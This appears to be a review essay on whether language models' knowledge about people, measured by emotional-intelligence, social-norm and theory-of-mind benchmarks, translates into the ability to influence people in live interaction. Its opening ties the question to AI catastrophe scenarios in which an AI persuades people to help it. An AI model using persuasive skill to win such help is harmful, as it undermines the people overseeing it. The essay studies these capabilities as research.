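# Knowing about people versus influencing them in live interaction: evidence from language models

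## What it means to know about people and to influence them

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of writing to produce text. It can explain that people keep promises because those who break their word lose the trust of others, because most people feel guilty about breaking it, and because a public commitment is harder to drop than a private one. Suppose the same model handles repairs for a landlord, and has to get a roofer who is overbooked and already late on an earlier job to promise to come on Thursday, and then to turn up. The model completes the first task by giving a correct answer, but whether it succeeds at the second depends on what the roofer does, which won't be known until Thursday.

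The explanation requires knowledge about people, while the roofer case requires social competence, the ability to bring about intended changes in what other people believe, decide or do. Many scenarios in which an advanced AI causes a catastrophe include a step where the AI talks people into helping it. People who write these scenarios tend to assume the AI has this skill because it knows so much. If knowledge about people does not also give an AI this skill, that step needs separate evidence.

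### Knowing that and knowing how

Declarative knowledge is knowledge that someone can state or pick out as a correct answer, such as how loss aversion works (people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain) or who in a company may approve a contract. Procedural knowledge is the ability to do something well, which shows in a person's performance whether or not they can explain it. Philosophers draw roughly the same distinction between "knowing that" and "knowing how".

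The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the view that an act is intelligent only because the agent considers some true proposition before or during it. In his main example, a strong chess player tells a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of, and the weak player memorises them all. The weak player may still play stupidly, because the right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, or if it does, he may not see that it fits the position or how to use it. Ryle's examples of know-how also include a social one, persuading juries, which he lists with cooking omelettes and designing dresses.

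Ryle concluded that applying knowledge is a skill, and that no stock of extra truths can replace it. If the weak player learned a rule for when to apply the maxims, he could still apply that rule badly, so he would need another rule for applying it, and so on. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of considering a rule, no intelligent act could ever begin.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a weakness in the argument. The regress arises only if using knowledge is itself something people do on purpose. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without first deciding to think about it, and someone leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically. If knowledge can guide action this directly, the regress does not start.

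Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, went further and argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their analysis, a woman knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way in which she herself could swim. But suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "that is a way you could swim". The beginner believes it but still can't swim. Defenders of the analysis, called intellectualists, reply that the beginner knows the proposition only by observation, whereas a swimmer knows it under a "practical mode of presentation", in a form she can act on. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this reply cannot save the theory. Others find the notion obscure, or suspect that it presupposes the know-how it is meant to explain. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has made the most concrete attempt to explain the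 notion. She compares a practical representation to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the system can already execute.

Both camps accept that a person can understand a true description of how to do something and still be unable to do it. They disagree about whether what the person lacks is knowledge of a fact. Whichever camp is right, a high score on questions about persuasion doesn't establish that the landlord's model can persuade.

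Success can also come without know-how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from Katherine Hawley in which Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe does not mind smoke, but he cannot stand the way she taps on the cigarette pack, which she does without noticing. Susie annoys Joe whenever she tries, yet most philosophers would deny that she knows how to annoy him. A persuader may likewise have a real effect on people that does not come from the technique the persuader would name. Such an effect is fragile, because Susie would fail to annoy Joe if the pack were softer.

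### Talking as an expert does and doing what the expert does

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades among the physicists who built detectors for gravitational waves, and found that he could take part competently in their technical arguments without being a physicist. He and Robert Evans developed a theory of expertise from this experience. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about that work as its practitioners do, which people acquire through long immersion in their talk. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) base the distinction on the claim that a community needs both its language and its practices, but one member can come to understand the practices through the language alone. Someone who spends enough time with cyclists could learn to say everything there is to say about riding a bicycle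 without ever getting on one, but would not learn how to ride.

Interactional expertise is more demanding than it sounds. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, director of the American detector project LIGO, about whether the project understood its sources of noise well enough to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise down to nearly the level required, and that the extra length would reduce it the rest of the way. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the "power-recycled" configuration that the large machine would need. Barish conceded that it had not and that some noise could depend on the configuration. But he called such noise technical and boring, and in Collins and Evans's account he held to that for the rest of the argument. Collins had raised a good objection in a live argument with the head of the project,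 but he had not changed Barish's mind.

Collins later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in an imitation game, a test in which judges compare a pretender's answers with those of a real member of the group. It helped him that the organisers banned mathematical and personal questions and edited out signs of style. Collins and Evans nonetheless propose, as a bold conjecture, that interactional expertise can in principle become so good that no test using language alone could distinguish it from a practitioner's expertise. They half expected experiments with blind people to reveal a limit but found none, although they now think that some congenital conditions require amending the conjecture.

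The distinction fits a system trained on text especially well, because such a system has learned how people in many trades talk about their work without practising any of it. If the conjecture is even roughly right, a written exam cannot distinguish a model that could do the work from one that could only discuss it.

Collins himself doubts that models have the language in full. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he objects to the common habit of equating the internet with the sum of human knowledge. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early type of gas laser. Scientists who worked from circuit diagrams stood its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode.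 This kept one lead short, which was essential, but the literature did not include the explanation until later. Companies and families surely have habits of this kind too, such as whose approval really counts, or which polite phrase means no.

Collins and Thorne also ran a small test that bears on knowing what somebody wants. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one with a car and two with goats. The host then opens another box to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining box doubles the chance of getting the car. Collins and Thorne set the game "after the apocalypse" and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 language models they tried, in late April 2025, recommended switching. Ten people were given an explanation of the original puzzle, and all of them raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat. Like Ryle's chess player,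 the models had a correct maxim but did not attend to the particular case. The evidence is weak because the researchers discarded four of 14 human replies, the models are long out of date, and Collins and Thorne expected later models to pass once people had written about the puzzle.

Collins and Thorne's larger conclusion, that models match doctoral students at searching the literature but not at original thought, has not held up. In July 2026, work with the AI model Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026, *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*). The narrower point about unwritten knowledge is harder to dismiss, though it concerns models' access to that knowledge more than their ability. Collins and Thorne allow that a model placed inside an expert group might learn a good deal from the conversation.

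Persuasion fits this scheme awkwardly. Talking about surgery is different from performing it, but a persuader who works in writing produces only sentences, as a language model does. The distinction between talking and doing is then between sentences about persuading people and sentences that persuade a particular person. Fluency should therefore help a model more with persuasion than it would in a laser laboratory, though experiments are needed to show how much more. The term "interactional expertise" should not be taken to settle the question, because it refers to command of a field's talk. Collins and Evans use a separate term, "interactive ability", for skill in dealing with people.

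### What a model can learn from text

As Collins describes, developers first train a language model on an enormous body of human writing to predict how text continues, then adjust it using people's rankings of its answers. The human writing describes influence at length, in textbooks, memoirs, novels and sales manuals, but seldom records exactly who said what to whom and whether the listener acted differently a month later.

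Games show how much the missing feedback matters. A program can play millions of games of chess against itself, note which moves led to victory, and surpass every human player within days. Chuma and colleagues describe theorem-proving systems that learn the same way: a network proposes a step, an exact checker accepts or rejects it, and the network is trained on the result. The roofer has no such checker, and nobody can run his week a million times. The human rankings do supply feedback, but it comes from a rater who judges how an answer reads, not from the person the answer is meant to influence.

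Ryle held that people can be told truths but learn procedures only through practice and correction, which would suggest that a model trained on text is well informed but socially clumsy. However, the training text also contains many actual conversations, including negotiations, interviews and quarrels. To predict a skilled negotiator's next line, a model has to produce something like what the negotiator would say. It may therefore learn the negotiator's techniques by imitation, even where the text doesn't show which ones worked.

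### The steps from knowledge to influence

Using a general truth about promises to get a roofer onto the roof takes several separate skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at the next.

1. General knowledge covers what holds for people or institutions at large, such as why people keep promises.
2. Prediction of a particular person means working out what this roofer will do if, say, the landlord offers more money or threatens to hire someone else.
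3. Elicitation is asking or prompting someone so as to learn what they know, want or have experienced. The roofer may be late because a supplier let him down, and no theory of promises contains that fact.
4. Choice of a move means deciding what to say or offer next in view of all this. An accurate prediction that the roofer will make excuses does not yet tell the model what to do about them.
5. Delivery in real time takes place in live interaction, an exchange in which each side responds to the other's last move, so that the model cannot see the whole problem in advance.
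6. Effect is the change in the target, the person whom the persuader is trying to influence. Researchers estimate it by comparison with a control group and usually report this persuasive effect in percentage points, because some roofers would have come anyway.
7. Persistence is whether the change lasts. The roofer says yes on Monday, and on Wednesday a better-paying customer rings.

Real conversations do not follow these steps in order. The roofer's reply to an offer is also information about him, so the model repeatedly returns to prediction and elicitation during delivery. A persuader can also skip steps. Using an argument that works on most people doesn't require understanding this particular listener or asking him questions, so a persuader with enough good arguments might do very well while knowing almost nothing about him.

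Experiments differ greatly in how much of the path from general knowledge to lasting influence they test. A multiple-choice test about social norms covers only general knowledge. A researcher can measure an effect by asking people for their opinion before and after a chat with a model and comparing the change with a control group's, but may learn little about which earlier step produced it. To find out whether the effect lasts, the researcher has to ask the same people again weeks later or, better, look at what they did.

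## What tests of knowledge about people and institutions show

The easiest way to find out what a language model knows about people is to give it a test with a fixed answer key. Researchers compare the model's answers with the key or with the answers of human volunteers. Models beat the average person on tests about emotions, workplace tact and social norms, often by a wide margin. They do less well when a question depends on what one particular person knows.

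### Emotions and conduct at work

In emotional-intelligence tests, test-takers read short stories and judge what a character feels or what would help them. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and test-takers choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models around January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

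In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on harder questions in English and Chinese. On the questions with a right answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 57% in English and 64% in Chinese, and GPT-5 came second in both. All nine models did worse on emotions that a person hides, and none scored above about 38% on these in English. In one scene, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that he was hurt, but according to the answer key he was dissatisfied.

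Workplace situational-judgement tests describe an awkward moment and ask for the best response. In one item that Schlegel and colleagues used, a colleague tells you in tears that he has lost his job and that you will take over his projects, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The options range from listening until he calms down, at the risk of being late, to starting on the handover at once. The correct answer comes from a theory of conflict management, which specifies when to accommodate, compromise, compete and so on. A model that has read the theory therefore has an advantage on the test, but that advantage may be of little use with a real colleague.

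*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) used a teamwork test with an unpublished scoring key that came from 109 experts. The test has 12 situations, and scores range from −24 to 24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has long been superseded, averaged 19.4, compared with 14.2 for 276 applicants for pilot training, a group that tends to do well on these tests. ChatGPT and Gemini scored about the same as the applicants. In one situation, none of the five chatbots picked the best response in any of its ten attempts, though 59% of the applicants did.

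Writing a response is harder than picking one, and *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests it with a game in which the player, a human-resources officer, handles difficult situations by email. Models passed 48% to 54% of the scenarios and people passed 23.5%, while emails that people drafted and a model then rewrote could do better than either. But GPT-4o marked the emails, so the scores partly reflect how a language model rates emails, and they don't measure how an actual employee would have reacted. The ratings also depend on which model is the judge. In a comparison of ten models, the weaker ones rated blunt messages higher and the stronger ones rated tactful messages higher.

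### Social norms and the results of experiments

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with 555 Americans on 555 questions about how appropriate a behaviour is in a particular setting, on a scale from 0 to 9. The questions combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings, and included laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus and reading in church. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average rating than any of the Americans did. In August 2025, GPT-5 came closer than 97.8% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro closer than 98.7%.

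The comparison favours the models, because the researchers asked them to estimate the average rating but asked people for their own. Someone may know that most people dislike singing on buses and still not mind it. Strimling and colleagues answer that people who rate appropriateness are estimating a shared standard, which seems partly right. Some of GPT-4.5's errors were large. For example, it rated reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it at 6.4, perhaps because they pictured a prayer book. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes, so asking several of them would not remove the errors.

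Predicting an experiment's result comes closer to persuasion, since it means predicting how people will respond to something done to them. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 US survey experiments and had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would answer after seeing each version of the material. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The model was better at ranking the effects than at estimating their size. In a commentary on the published study, Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones.

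The newest results come from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave models the plans that economists register before a study, and compared the models' forecasts with results that came out after their training data ended, so the models could not have read them. Most of the studies were randomised trials, though two concerned bans on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome varies from person to person. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082. This is a real improvement, but most of the effects were small, and even the cruder forecast had small errors. The models also gave a range with each forecast, and the ranges were wider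 for the effects that proved harder to predict. Vivalt had no human forecasts for the same studies.

These results are all averages over many people, but the landlord is dealing with one roofer. Even the averages can be wrong in a way that matters for influence. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small, older models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of changing minds about the climate. The simulated answers were about as close to the real ones as those from simple statistical models. But the language models' estimates of the interventions' average effects were off by about 9 percentage points, twice the error of the statistical models, and their errors were largest for behavior. Among the real participants, climate belief and action were barely correlated (0.11), while in GPT-4o-mini's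 simulation the correlation was 0.39. If the roofer agreed that promises matter, a persuader with the same bias would put too much weight on that as a sign of what he will do.

### False beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to reason with those attributions. The classic test of it is a story about a false belief. Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, Anne moves it under the couch, and the question is where Sally will look when she returns. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, recount a well-known study from 2024 in which GPT-4 solved 75% of such problems, about as many as six-year-olds do. On a set of very short stories about where things are, GPT-5.4 gets 90%, according to Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*

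Yang and colleagues wrote a harder version, in which the question doesn't hint that beliefs matter. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog in the park. Deeper in the brush, the dog has stopped beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark calls the dog. The model must predict whether he will next look for the dog or phone the emergency services. He can't know about the injured person, so he will look for the dog. On 500 such stories, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 69% and GPT-5.4 scored 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Two human annotators, who answered 50 questions each, scored 92%. Longer reasoning did not clearly improve the models' scores. Stronger models have come out since.

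Yang and colleagues then told the models to pay attention to what the character knows. Accuracy rose by 15 percentage points on average, and the best model reached 85%. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that models do not understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge. It could as easily mean that the models can keep track of a character's knowledge but often don't unless reminded, much like Ryle's weak chess player, who knows the maxims but doesn't apply them.

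### Laws and the rules of organisations

A bar exam tests whether a would-be lawyer knows enough law to practise. A typical question might describe a contract that an employee signed without authority and ask whether it binds the company. Mittelstädt and colleagues mention that ChatGPT had passed parts of a bar exam by 2024.

Law is well suited to a system that learns from text, because legislatures publish statutes and courts write down their reasons. How the employee's own company works is harder to learn, because much of it is unwritten. A public exam cannot cover the unwritten part, and a model can learn it only if people provide the information, either unprompted or in reply to its questions.

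### What a score predicts in people and in models

Employers use situational-judgement tests because the scores are related to conduct. According to research that Mittelstädt and colleagues review, people who do well on these tests tend to perform better in their jobs and in teams, and to behave more helpfully and with more empathy. For emotional intelligence, Schlegel and colleagues cite a similar finding that people who know more about emotions come across as warmer and more competent in conflicts at work.

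Even in people, emotional-intelligence test scores are only loosely linked to what they do. When Schlegel and colleagues gave volunteers two different tests, the scores correlated at only about 0.32, so neither test could be a precise guide to behaviour. People also vary in how much they use what they know, because they get tired or cross, or sometimes prefer not to understand what someone else is feeling. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that a model, which doesn't get tired or cross, could apply its knowledge every time. That would be an advantage if the model uses the same knowledge in conversation as it does to answer the tests.

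Picking the better option in a situational-judgement test uses declarative knowledge, although psychologists often say these tests measure procedural knowledge, meaning knowledge of which behaviour works. Whether someone who scores well would also behave well has to be inferred. That inference is reasonable for people, presumably because most people who can recognise a tactful reply learned to do so by dealing with others. A language model learned it from text, and Mittelstädt and colleagues say it is unclear whether chatbots with higher scores also behave better.

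One reason for doubt is that models may have memorised the answers. The story of Sally and Anne has been in print since 1985. Hu and colleagues add that a company can keep training a model on the very items it got wrong. They compare this to a calculator that looks up answers in a table instead of multiplying, and adds an entry whenever it makes a mistake, so its score improves but its method stays the same. Memorisation cannot explain every result, however, because the key to the teamwork test was not public and the results in Vivalt's study did not yet exist. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new test items, and human raters judged 88% of them not closely similar to any of the originals.

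Models can also fail when a test is changed slightly, and their answers can vary between runs. In one test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside, and reads the label. GPT-3.5 and several other older models correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. When researchers made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, models that had solved the original still answered chocolate. In the teamwork test, Gemini sometimes chose an option as the best response in one run and as the worst in another, which is a reason to put little trust in its total score.

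Psychologists have checked whether people with higher scores also perform better in interaction, and the same check can be made on models. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compared nine openly available models on cognitive tests, academic question sets and dialogue games such as Taboo. In Taboo, one player has to get another to guess a word without using certain obvious clues. Theory of mind scores correlated more strongly with success in the games than with the academic results. Momentè and colleagues call the analysis speculative, and helping someone guess a word is very different from changing what they want.

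Lv and colleagues' tests of nine models give the opposite impression. The models answered questions and also replied to people in distress, and another model compared the replies in pairs to produce a ranking. GPT-5 came second on the questions but last in the Chinese dialogues and eighth in the English ones. In one dialogue, a woman has cooked a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a present, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then listed ways to raise the matter with him. Doubao, a Chinese model that scored lower on the questions, put her hurt into words. Across the nine models, the two rankings correlate at about −0.3 in each language, which is not a clear relation for so few models.

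GPT-5 did poorly partly because of its style. It scored very low for sounding natural, but in English it came second for helping people regulate their emotions. None of the ratings came from people in distress.

### Whether one model of people lies behind the answers

Comparisons between models cannot show how any one of them gets its answers. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single model's answers about people were consistent with one another. Someone with a theory of mind uses the same theory to predict what a person will do and to explain what the person has done, and can apply it to different subjects, such as fruit or films.

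In the first task, Jason stands beside a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o what the containers held, what Jason believed they held and which fruit he liked, then asked which container he would open. Walking to the basket makes sense only if he thinks everything in the box is fruit he dislikes. Across all 243 combinations, GPT-4o's answers agreed best with a set of rules that imitates human judgement by weighing beliefs, desires and effort. The task is easy because the rules choose the box 85% of the time, but the full rules still matched GPT-4o's answers better than always choosing the box did.

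The next task used the same logic with a different story. At a film festival, one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and the visitor has beliefs about the films' genres and likes or dislikes each genre. The early film corresponds to the box and the late one to the basket, so the answers for the two stories should match case by case, but they correlated at only 0.48. Muchovej and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to work backwards from what the character did. Its conclusions about what he believed matched fairly well between the two stories (0.78), but those about what he wanted hardly matched (0.18).

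GPT-4o's predictions did not reliably match its explanations, even within a single story. Muchovej and colleagues tested this by putting the beliefs and preferences that GPT-4o inferred from a person's action back into the original question and asking it to predict the action. For example, if GPT-4o is told that Jason crossed the room and infers that he dislikes apples and thought the box held only apples, it should predict that he crosses the room when given that preference and belief. Having a separate, sound theory for each topic, such as fruit or films, would not explain inconsistency within the same story.

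GPT-4o also failed a stricter version of the test, based on Bayes' rule, P(*m* | *a*, *n*) ∝ P(*a*, *n* | *m*) · P(*m*). Here *m* is the belief or desire to be inferred, *a* is the action, and *n* is the other information GPT-4o has about the character's mind. Under this rule, the more likely GPT-4o rates the action given a belief or desire, the more likely it should rate that belief or desire after seeing the action.

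Muchovej and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions of actions are unrelated to its inferences about minds. The lenient test doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the two could be related without agreeing perfectly. The two stories may also be less equivalent than they look, since a festival visitor might happily wait 85 minutes even if Jason would rather not walk 50 steps. The study covers one model, released in May 2024, and judges it against a perfectly consistent reasoner, a standard that ordinary people might not meet either.

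If newer models have the same weakness, it would make them less effective at persuasion. A model might correctly predict that the roofer will make excuses. When he does, it might attribute them to a motive that played no part in its prediction, and then plan its next offer around that motive. The evidence so far concerns only literal theory of mind, which is the ability to predict correctly what another agent believes or will do, and not whether a model acts on a good prediction.

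### Failures that come from the test

Hu and colleagues point out that a model can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with other minds. When the popcorn bag is transparent, the solver must work out what transparency implies as well as what Sam believes. People also do worse on this version, though not as badly as the models did. Wording can mislead more subtly, as when the text adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. Someone watching the scene would never have thought about the smell, but a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned it and decide that the label must be what counts.

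The story of Mark and his dog is open to the same objection. Stories usually mention a bleeding stranger in the bushes because somebody is about to find him, so a model that has read many stories may be predicting the plot rather than what Mark would do. The human annotators were not misled, but there were only two.

Tests of live interaction add further demands. The model has to follow the rules of a game, remember a long exchange and perhaps reply in a fixed format, and it can fail at any of these even if it understands the other person well. Hu and colleagues recommend control conditions that check whether a model can cope with such demands. In a negotiation game, for instance, researchers could tell the model exactly what the other side wants. If it still loses, the loss can't be explained by a failure to work out what the other side wants.

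Why the model failed matters for judging what it could do with small changes, even if it makes no difference to the landlord whose roof is leaking. In Yang and colleagues' test, an instruction to pay attention to what the character knows closed a good part of the gap with people, and anyone who deploys a model can add such an instruction.

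## From predicting another agent to choosing the right action

Suppose the landlord's model correctly predicts that the roofer will promise to come on Thursday and then not turn up. The prediction is useful only if it changes what the model does, such as by leading it to line up a second roofer. People take this step so readily that tests of human theory of mind seldom check for it. Someone who knows that Sally will look for her sandwich on the table can tell her it is on the couch without being taught to. Language models, however, can make the right prediction and then fail to use it when choosing what to do.

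### Prediction error and regret

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that most theory of mind tests for language models are broken because they measure only how well a model predicts another agent, which is called literal theory of mind. Functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's actions to another agent in a way that serves one's goal, is what matters when a model deals with someone. They scored the two abilities separately.

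The score for literal theory of mind is a prediction error. Let *a* be the other agent's moves over T rounds and *â* the model's predictions of them. The error is D(φ(*a*), φ(*â*)), where φ picks out the aspect of behaviour that matters and D measures how far apart the two results are. For example, φ could turn a series of moves into the intention behind them. In their experiments, Riemer and colleagues compared the moves directly and calculated the percentage that the model got wrong.

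The score for functional theory of mind is regret, the reward the best possible policy would have earned minus the reward the model actually earned. If *b*ₜ is what the best policy against this particular opponent earns in round t, and *r*ₜ is what the model earns, then

regret = Σ (*b*ₜ − *r*ₜ), with t running from 1 to T.

The formula does not mention beliefs, so a player could reach zero regret without ever forming a picture of the opponent's mind.

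The two scores diverged in Rock, Paper, Scissors. Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds against a program that always made the same move, say Rock. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best policy against Rock is to always play Paper, which earns 1 point per round. A player who mixes the three moves evenly earns ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) = 0 points per round on average. The even mix's regret, or shortfall from the best policy, is 1 point per round, or 100 over the game.

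LLAMA-2 70B, an open model from 2023, did hardly better than the even mix, with a regret of 0.971 per round. Yet when the researchers asked it separately what the program would do next, it was right 96.8% of the time. If it had played the winning reply to each of its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.048 per round. A wrong prediction would have added 1 point of regret in a round that it tied and 2 in a round that it lost.

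The even mix is defensible in game theory because no opponent can find a pattern in it, so it guarantees an average of 0 even against an expert. Riemer and colleagues reply that this protects a player against the worst possible opponent, but a deployed model mostly meets people who play imperfectly and may not be opponents at all. There is also little reason for such caution after an opponent has played Rock for 90 rounds.

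Riemer and colleagues then made prediction unnecessary by telling a newer model, LLAMA-3 70B, which move the opposing program was about to make. The model's regret was still 0.238 per round, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximising the reward. A simple learning program that kept a table of past results had a regret of 0.083, although it knew neither the payoffs nor the opponent's plans. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, LLAMA-3's regret was about 0.8. It fell to between 0.2 and 0.25 when the researchers removed either the payoff table or the history of play from the prompt. This improvement suggests that the model probably had trouble with the long prompt, and that its poor play may have had little to do with reasoning about the other player.

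Frontier models have since overcome the failure at Rock, Paper, Scissors. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that, in games of 300 rounds against 15 different programs, frontier models won more often than people did and beat more complex opponents. Formulas fitted to the players' choices suggested that the models also represented their opponents in a more sophisticated way. People are not especially good at spotting such patterns, but the result is still an improvement on LLAMA-2, which failed against an opponent that a child could beat.

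### From what someone knows to what they will do

Rock, Paper, Scissors requires hardly any knowledge of people. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests for a similar gap in everyday situations, using 1,147 two-sentence stories that language models wrote and human annotators checked. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three separate questions: whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

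Gu and colleagues later added newer models. GPT-5 correctly answered 98.5% of the questions about awareness, 64.4% of those about behaviour and 40.0% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each. GPT-5 therefore usually classified people like Mary as unreasonable for ignoring something, even though it almost always answered correctly that they were unaware of it. The highest scores were 84.1% on behaviour, from OpenAI's o1-preview, and 65.8% on reasonableness, from DeepSeek-R1.

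The gap depends on the topic. In stories about health products, the models predicted behaviour almost as well as awareness, possibly because safety training has made them more careful about health. The objection about Mark and his dog also applies to the stories, since writers seldom mention mould unless somebody is going to find it. That can't be the whole explanation, because people's answers to the three questions were more consistent than the models'.

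*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In the first task, a model gets part of a conversation and identifies what one speaker believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, or how much the speaker trusts the other. In the second, it gets only a description of these mental states and picks which of four continuations fits them. Most of the 14 models scored above 80% on the first task and near or below the 25% expected from guessing on the second. GPT-5 averaged about 95% on the first and 16% on the second. Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest gap, with 98% to 99% on the first task and 80% to 87% on the second.

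The test probably measures both how well a model can foresee what people will say and how well it can tell similar passages apart. A model that could not connect mental states with behaviour at all would score about 25%, so a model that scores 16% must be picking the wrong options more often than chance. GPT-4o had written those options to resemble the right one closely. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with pieces of unrelated conversations, GPT-5 scored 95% on the counselling dialogues. The human checkers also disagreed so often about the second task that the researchers kept only 54% of the items. A professional counsellor did answer all 20 items in a sample correctly, but a second expert scored 80%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro.

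Yadav and colleagues call the second task functional theory of mind, but by Riemer and colleagues' definition it is literal, because the model predicts what someone else will say rather than acting itself. The question about what Mary will do is also literal. These two tests reveal a gap between inferring someone's mental state and predicting their behaviour, which arises before the model has to choose its own action. A model with this weakness might correctly infer that the roofer is embarrassed about being late but not predict that he will stop answering the phone.

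### Acting with partners

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) made the models act. In nearly all its tasks, two or three AI agents move around a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some rooms, has private information and may send only a few messages. For instance, one agent may have to put a bowl on a table, while another has to find out that the bowl is there. The team succeeds if every object ends up in the required state. Afterwards, the researchers ask the agents what the others know.

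On the hard tasks, the seven frontier models answered an average of 45% of the belief questions correctly but completed only about 5% of the tasks in a single attempt. No model completed any task in all three of its attempts, though this stricter measure is not directly comparable with the belief score.

Juneja and colleagues included a task only after checking that agents could complete it when every agent had all the information, so trouble handling objects does not explain the failures. They examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent knew which cabinet the team needed but told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent kept asking a partner to do something in a room the partner could not enter.

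The 0% needs caution because the hard tasks were designed to be hard. The software that generated them worked from examples, 90% of which were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed. Completing a task also requires a series of correct moves by several agents, while a belief question requires only one correct answer. On the standard tasks, the best models did better at completing tasks than at answering belief questions. Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of its attempts but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly, and Gemini Pro's figures were 39.2% and 27.5%.

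*ToMAS* (2026) warns that coordination in any team of AI agents can fail because of the communication protocol, the tools or the system's design, regardless of what anyone believes.

*Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* introduces another benchmark, Theory of Mind-to-Action (ToMA), which covers both cooperative and competitive situations. The paper reports that models often infer correctly what others think but then choose actions that do not fit those inferences. It proposes making the model analyse the other agents' mental states before it decides what to do.

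Other results are more favourable to the models. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether a model can lead others to a particular belief through its actions, without talking to them. This is close to planning theory of mind, which means using a causal model of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them. GPT-5 outperformed the human participants, according to Prolific, a company that collaborated on the study. Both the models and the people were better at producing true beliefs than false ones.

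### Three explanations of the gap

Why would a model that knows what the other agent thinks choose the wrong action? A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, discusses three explanations:

- **The capacity is missing.** The model answers questions about beliefs by matching them to familiar patterns in text, and does not really keep track of what anyone believes.
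- **The capacity is present but not used unprompted.** The model can work out what the other agent believes, but doesn't do so unless something in the prompt raises the question.
- **The capacity is not connected to action selection.** The model works out the belief, but the result has no influence on the choice of action.

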